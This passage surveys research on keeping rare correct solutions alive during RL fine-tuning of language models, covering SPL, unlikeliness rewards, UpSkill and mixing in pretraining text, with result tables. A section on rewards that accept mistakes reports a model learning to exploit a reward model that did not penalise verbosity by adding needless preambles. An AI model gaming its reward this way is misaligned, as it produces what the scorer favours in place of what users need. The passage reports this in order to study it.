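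Applying this method to reasoning requires a way to recognise when two responses use the same approach. Both solutions to the combinatorics problem end in the same number, so counting final answers would treat them as one outcome and leave the rare method unprotected. If complete texts were counted instead, nearly every response would be unique, so all correct responses would get the same multiplier. On a small grid problem, IPS-GRPO kept reaching both destinations but narrowed to a few of the paths to each.

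### Rewarding unlikely proofs

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained the same Lean prover that Kruszewski and colleagues later used. After a GRPO run, the most likely correct proofs in each group had usually become more probable, but the least likely ones almost never had.

Their remedy ranks the 32 proofs sampled for each theorem from most to least probable under the current policy, starting at rank 0. A correct proof earns

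1 − 0.25 · (32 − rank)/32

and an incorrect one earns 0. The most probable proof therefore earns 0.75 if it is correct, and the least probable earns 0.99. Unlike MARA's bonus, this adjustment is limited in size, so an extremely improbable proof cannot dominate an update.

"Rewarding the Unlikely" also reports that taking several gradient steps on each batch helps the model learn unlikely proofs. GRPO stops raising a response's probability once it has grown by a set factor. Likely proofs reach that limit first, so later steps concentrate on the unlikely ones. A second pass over the batch adds about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes about 190 seconds.

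The table shows how many of 9,600 theorems each model proved during a single pass through the training set:

| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two gradient passes | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Both | 8,065 |

The last three runs also used a stronger KL penalty, 0.1 instead of 0.02. In a control run on held-out theorems, the stronger penalty alone stopped coverage from falling but raised it only slightly above the base model's. This agrees with Kruszewski and colleagues' result at the same penalty strength, although with GRPO's usual estimator it is unclear which direction of KL produced this effect.

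In a larger run with both changes, pass@128 rose from 83.1% to 88.8% on held-out theorems, but only from 49.2% to 50.6% on miniF2F, a standard benchmark. In Kruszewski and colleagues' test, the reward only kept coverage about level, so it may prevent losses more reliably than it adds new proofs.

Like alpha-DPG's bonus, the reward acts only on proofs that the policy samples, and a proof sampled 1% of the time is missing from 72% of groups of 32. He et al. also skip groups in which every proof is correct, so the reward doesn't help preserve rare proofs of easy theorems.

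#### Numbered strategies

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a strategy number in the prompt and rewards answers that are more probable under their own number than under the others. A user can then request one answer from each strategy. On GSM8K, pass@k rose by about 3% for Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B but fell for a smaller distilled model. The reward encourages answers to differ, but a distinctive phrase could satisfy it as well as a distinctive method. It also doesn't tie any number to a method that the reference model rarely used.

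### When the reward accepts a mistake

A rule that favours improbable good answers also favours improbable mistakes that the reward accepts. Suppose the checker on the combinatorics problem accepts a flawed shortcut that the reference model uses in 0.1% of its responses. Under either KL penalty, the shortcut makes up about 0.3% of the accepted answers at the optimum, the same share as in the reference model. Under MARA it makes up a third, because MARA gives the three accepted responses equal weight. If the same 0.1% is divided among a hundred different flawed answers, they make up 98% of the accepted answers under MARA.

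A forward-KL penalty has the opposite weakness, because it keeps low-reward answers, including the 6.7% of wrong answers in the earlier example. MARA almost eliminates them. The forward KL is more useful to a developer who fears that a rare skill is under-rewarded, since MARA does nothing for a response below its threshold. MARA is the better choice when the skill is reliably rewarded.

When scores are graded, making probability proportional to reward can also give most of the probability to poor outcomes. If one excellent outcome scores 1 and a hundred poor ones score 0.1 each, the poor ones together get 91% of the probability. Sinha and colleagues warn that preserving diversity can preserve undesirable modes that the reward does not penalise enough.

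*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a case of reward exploitation in training for diversity. The reward model did not penalise verbosity, and GLM-4-9B learned to open its answers with needless preambles. Deleting them raised its quality score from 2.74 to 3.30. The paper also notes that training without external data limits diversity to what the initial policy can produce.

### Weighting the two parts of the penalty

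Slocum and colleagues split the reverse KL into the same two parts as H-DPO: the cross-entropy, −E_pi[log ref], minus the policy's entropy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each part its own weight and maximises

E[r] − beta · cross-entropy + w · beta · entropy

The optimum is the tilted distribution raised to the power 1/w and renormalised. Slocum and colleagues call w a *global temperature* because it flattens the probabilities of whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens each next-token choice separately, so small errors can accumulate over a long answer. SPL raises w above 1 to preserve variety, while H-DPO's best results mostly came from lowering it below 1.

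On the combinatorics problem, with beta at 0.1 and each method treated as a single response, setting w to 2 raises the rare method's share from 3.2% to 15.3%. It also raises the share of wrong answers from 0.01% to 0.9% if they are all one response, or to 21% if they are a thousand equally likely responses. The increase is larger in the second case because flattening a distribution favors the group with the most responses.

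SPL can also protect a method that raters like slightly less, which MARA cannot do if the method falls below MARA's threshold. In the earlier geometry example, the coordinate method fell from 1% to about one in 5,700. With w at 1.2, it would still fall to about one in 1,350. Setting w to 10 would raise it to 30%, but text quality declines at such high values.

#### Diversity, repeated sampling and calibration

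Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on chat preferences and paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine combinations. It also beat sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens in six of them.

For mathematics, they trained another Mistral model and drew up to 128 answers to each problem:

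| Test | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, w = 1.1 | SPL, w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy GSM8K, one attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Medium GSM8K, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| Hard GSM8K, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| Medium MATH, 128 attempts | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| Hard MATH, 128 attempts | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

SPL did best on the hard problems, but the best w differed between datasets, and w = 1.2 did worse than DPO on hard GSM8K. SPL's gains also came with much lower accuracy on easy problems. When the researchers added min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less probable than the most likely one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K and SPL did best on hard MATH. A developer could therefore get some of the benefit from min-p sampling without retraining.

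All the models compared had already had preference training. The comparison shows that SPL finds more correct answers than DPO on some hard problems, but it doesn't show how many of the supervised model's rare solutions either method lost.

On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model overconfident. Raising w in SPL reduced calibration error, eventually below the base model's, while accuracy stayed similar. The options are already in the prompt, so the model can be well calibrated without having to produce an unusual solution.

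Like f-DPO, SPL in these experiments trained only on fixed pairs, so it did nothing directly for methods outside them.

### Mixing in pretraining text

The oldest of these remedies gives the policy data to rehearse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Initial runs lowered its scores on public language benchmarks, including SQuADv2 and DROP, which test reading comprehension. The researchers added a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

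gamma · E_text[log pi(text)]

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" added the log-likelihood of pretraining text to the reinforcement learning objective, weighted by a coefficient gamma of 27.8, and used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes. Maximising this term minimises a forward KL from the pretraining text to the policy, as with other imitation losses. The objective kept the usual reverse-KL penalty.

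The pretraining term covers pretraining text, whereas a forward-KL penalty towards the reference model would cover the reference's own answers to the training prompts. Pretraining text can protect a skill that few prompts call for, such as translating from Faroese, if the text contains Faroese. It would help preserve the generating-function solution only if the text contained similar solutions and the benefit carried over to the training prompt.

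Developers soon disagreed about whether the extra term was worthwhile. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that Anthropic's early RLHF improved its larger models on most benchmarks without any pretraining text. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes using pretraining text, but reports that the KL penalty was sufficient on benchmarks outside code and mathematics. The text had little effect when its weight was too small and interfered with learning from the reward when its weight was too large.

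#### What recent reports found

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) gives the most relevant evidence, because it measures coverage. Adding a small amount of pretraining text during reinforcement learning improved prediction of held-out pretraining text in all eight configurations. But it lowered both reasoning accuracy and coverage in most comparisons, so better prediction of pretraining text did not guarantee that the model would find more solutions. The paper tested only one proportion of text, and a different mixture might do better.

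Results from other kinds of fine-tuning are mixed. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing in general text even helped models learn the new task, reducing the task-specific data they needed by a factor of 1.87 for instruction following and 1.09 for code. *CapTrack* (2026) removed general data from training mixtures for legal tasks and found that the effect on forgetting varied with the model, the skill and the algorithm.

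Many developers who start from someone else's model cannot obtain its pretraining data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning examples instead. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. Jupiter-N's developers mixed some of that data with responses generated by the unmodified Nemotron model. This choice fits Chen and colleagues' finding that data close to the model's own output causes less forgetting than data from elsewhere.

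Rehearsal can also introduce solutions that the policy seldom samples. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained on written solutions and reward at the same time, with equal weight. This preserved general abilities as well as reinforcement learning alone did, while the recipes based on supervised fine-tuning lost 5 to 8 percentage points.

Training the policy to imitate responses from the unmodified reference model amounts to minimising a sampled estimate of the forward KL from the reference, so this form of rehearsal is also a change of divergence, as in DPH-RL. It can preserve a skill even if the policy stops producing it and, if developers store every response, even if the reward doesn't detect it. However, rare skills require many samples. To have a 95% chance of storing at least one example of a method that the reference uses in 1% of its responses to a prompt, a developer would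 need about 300 responses to that prompt.
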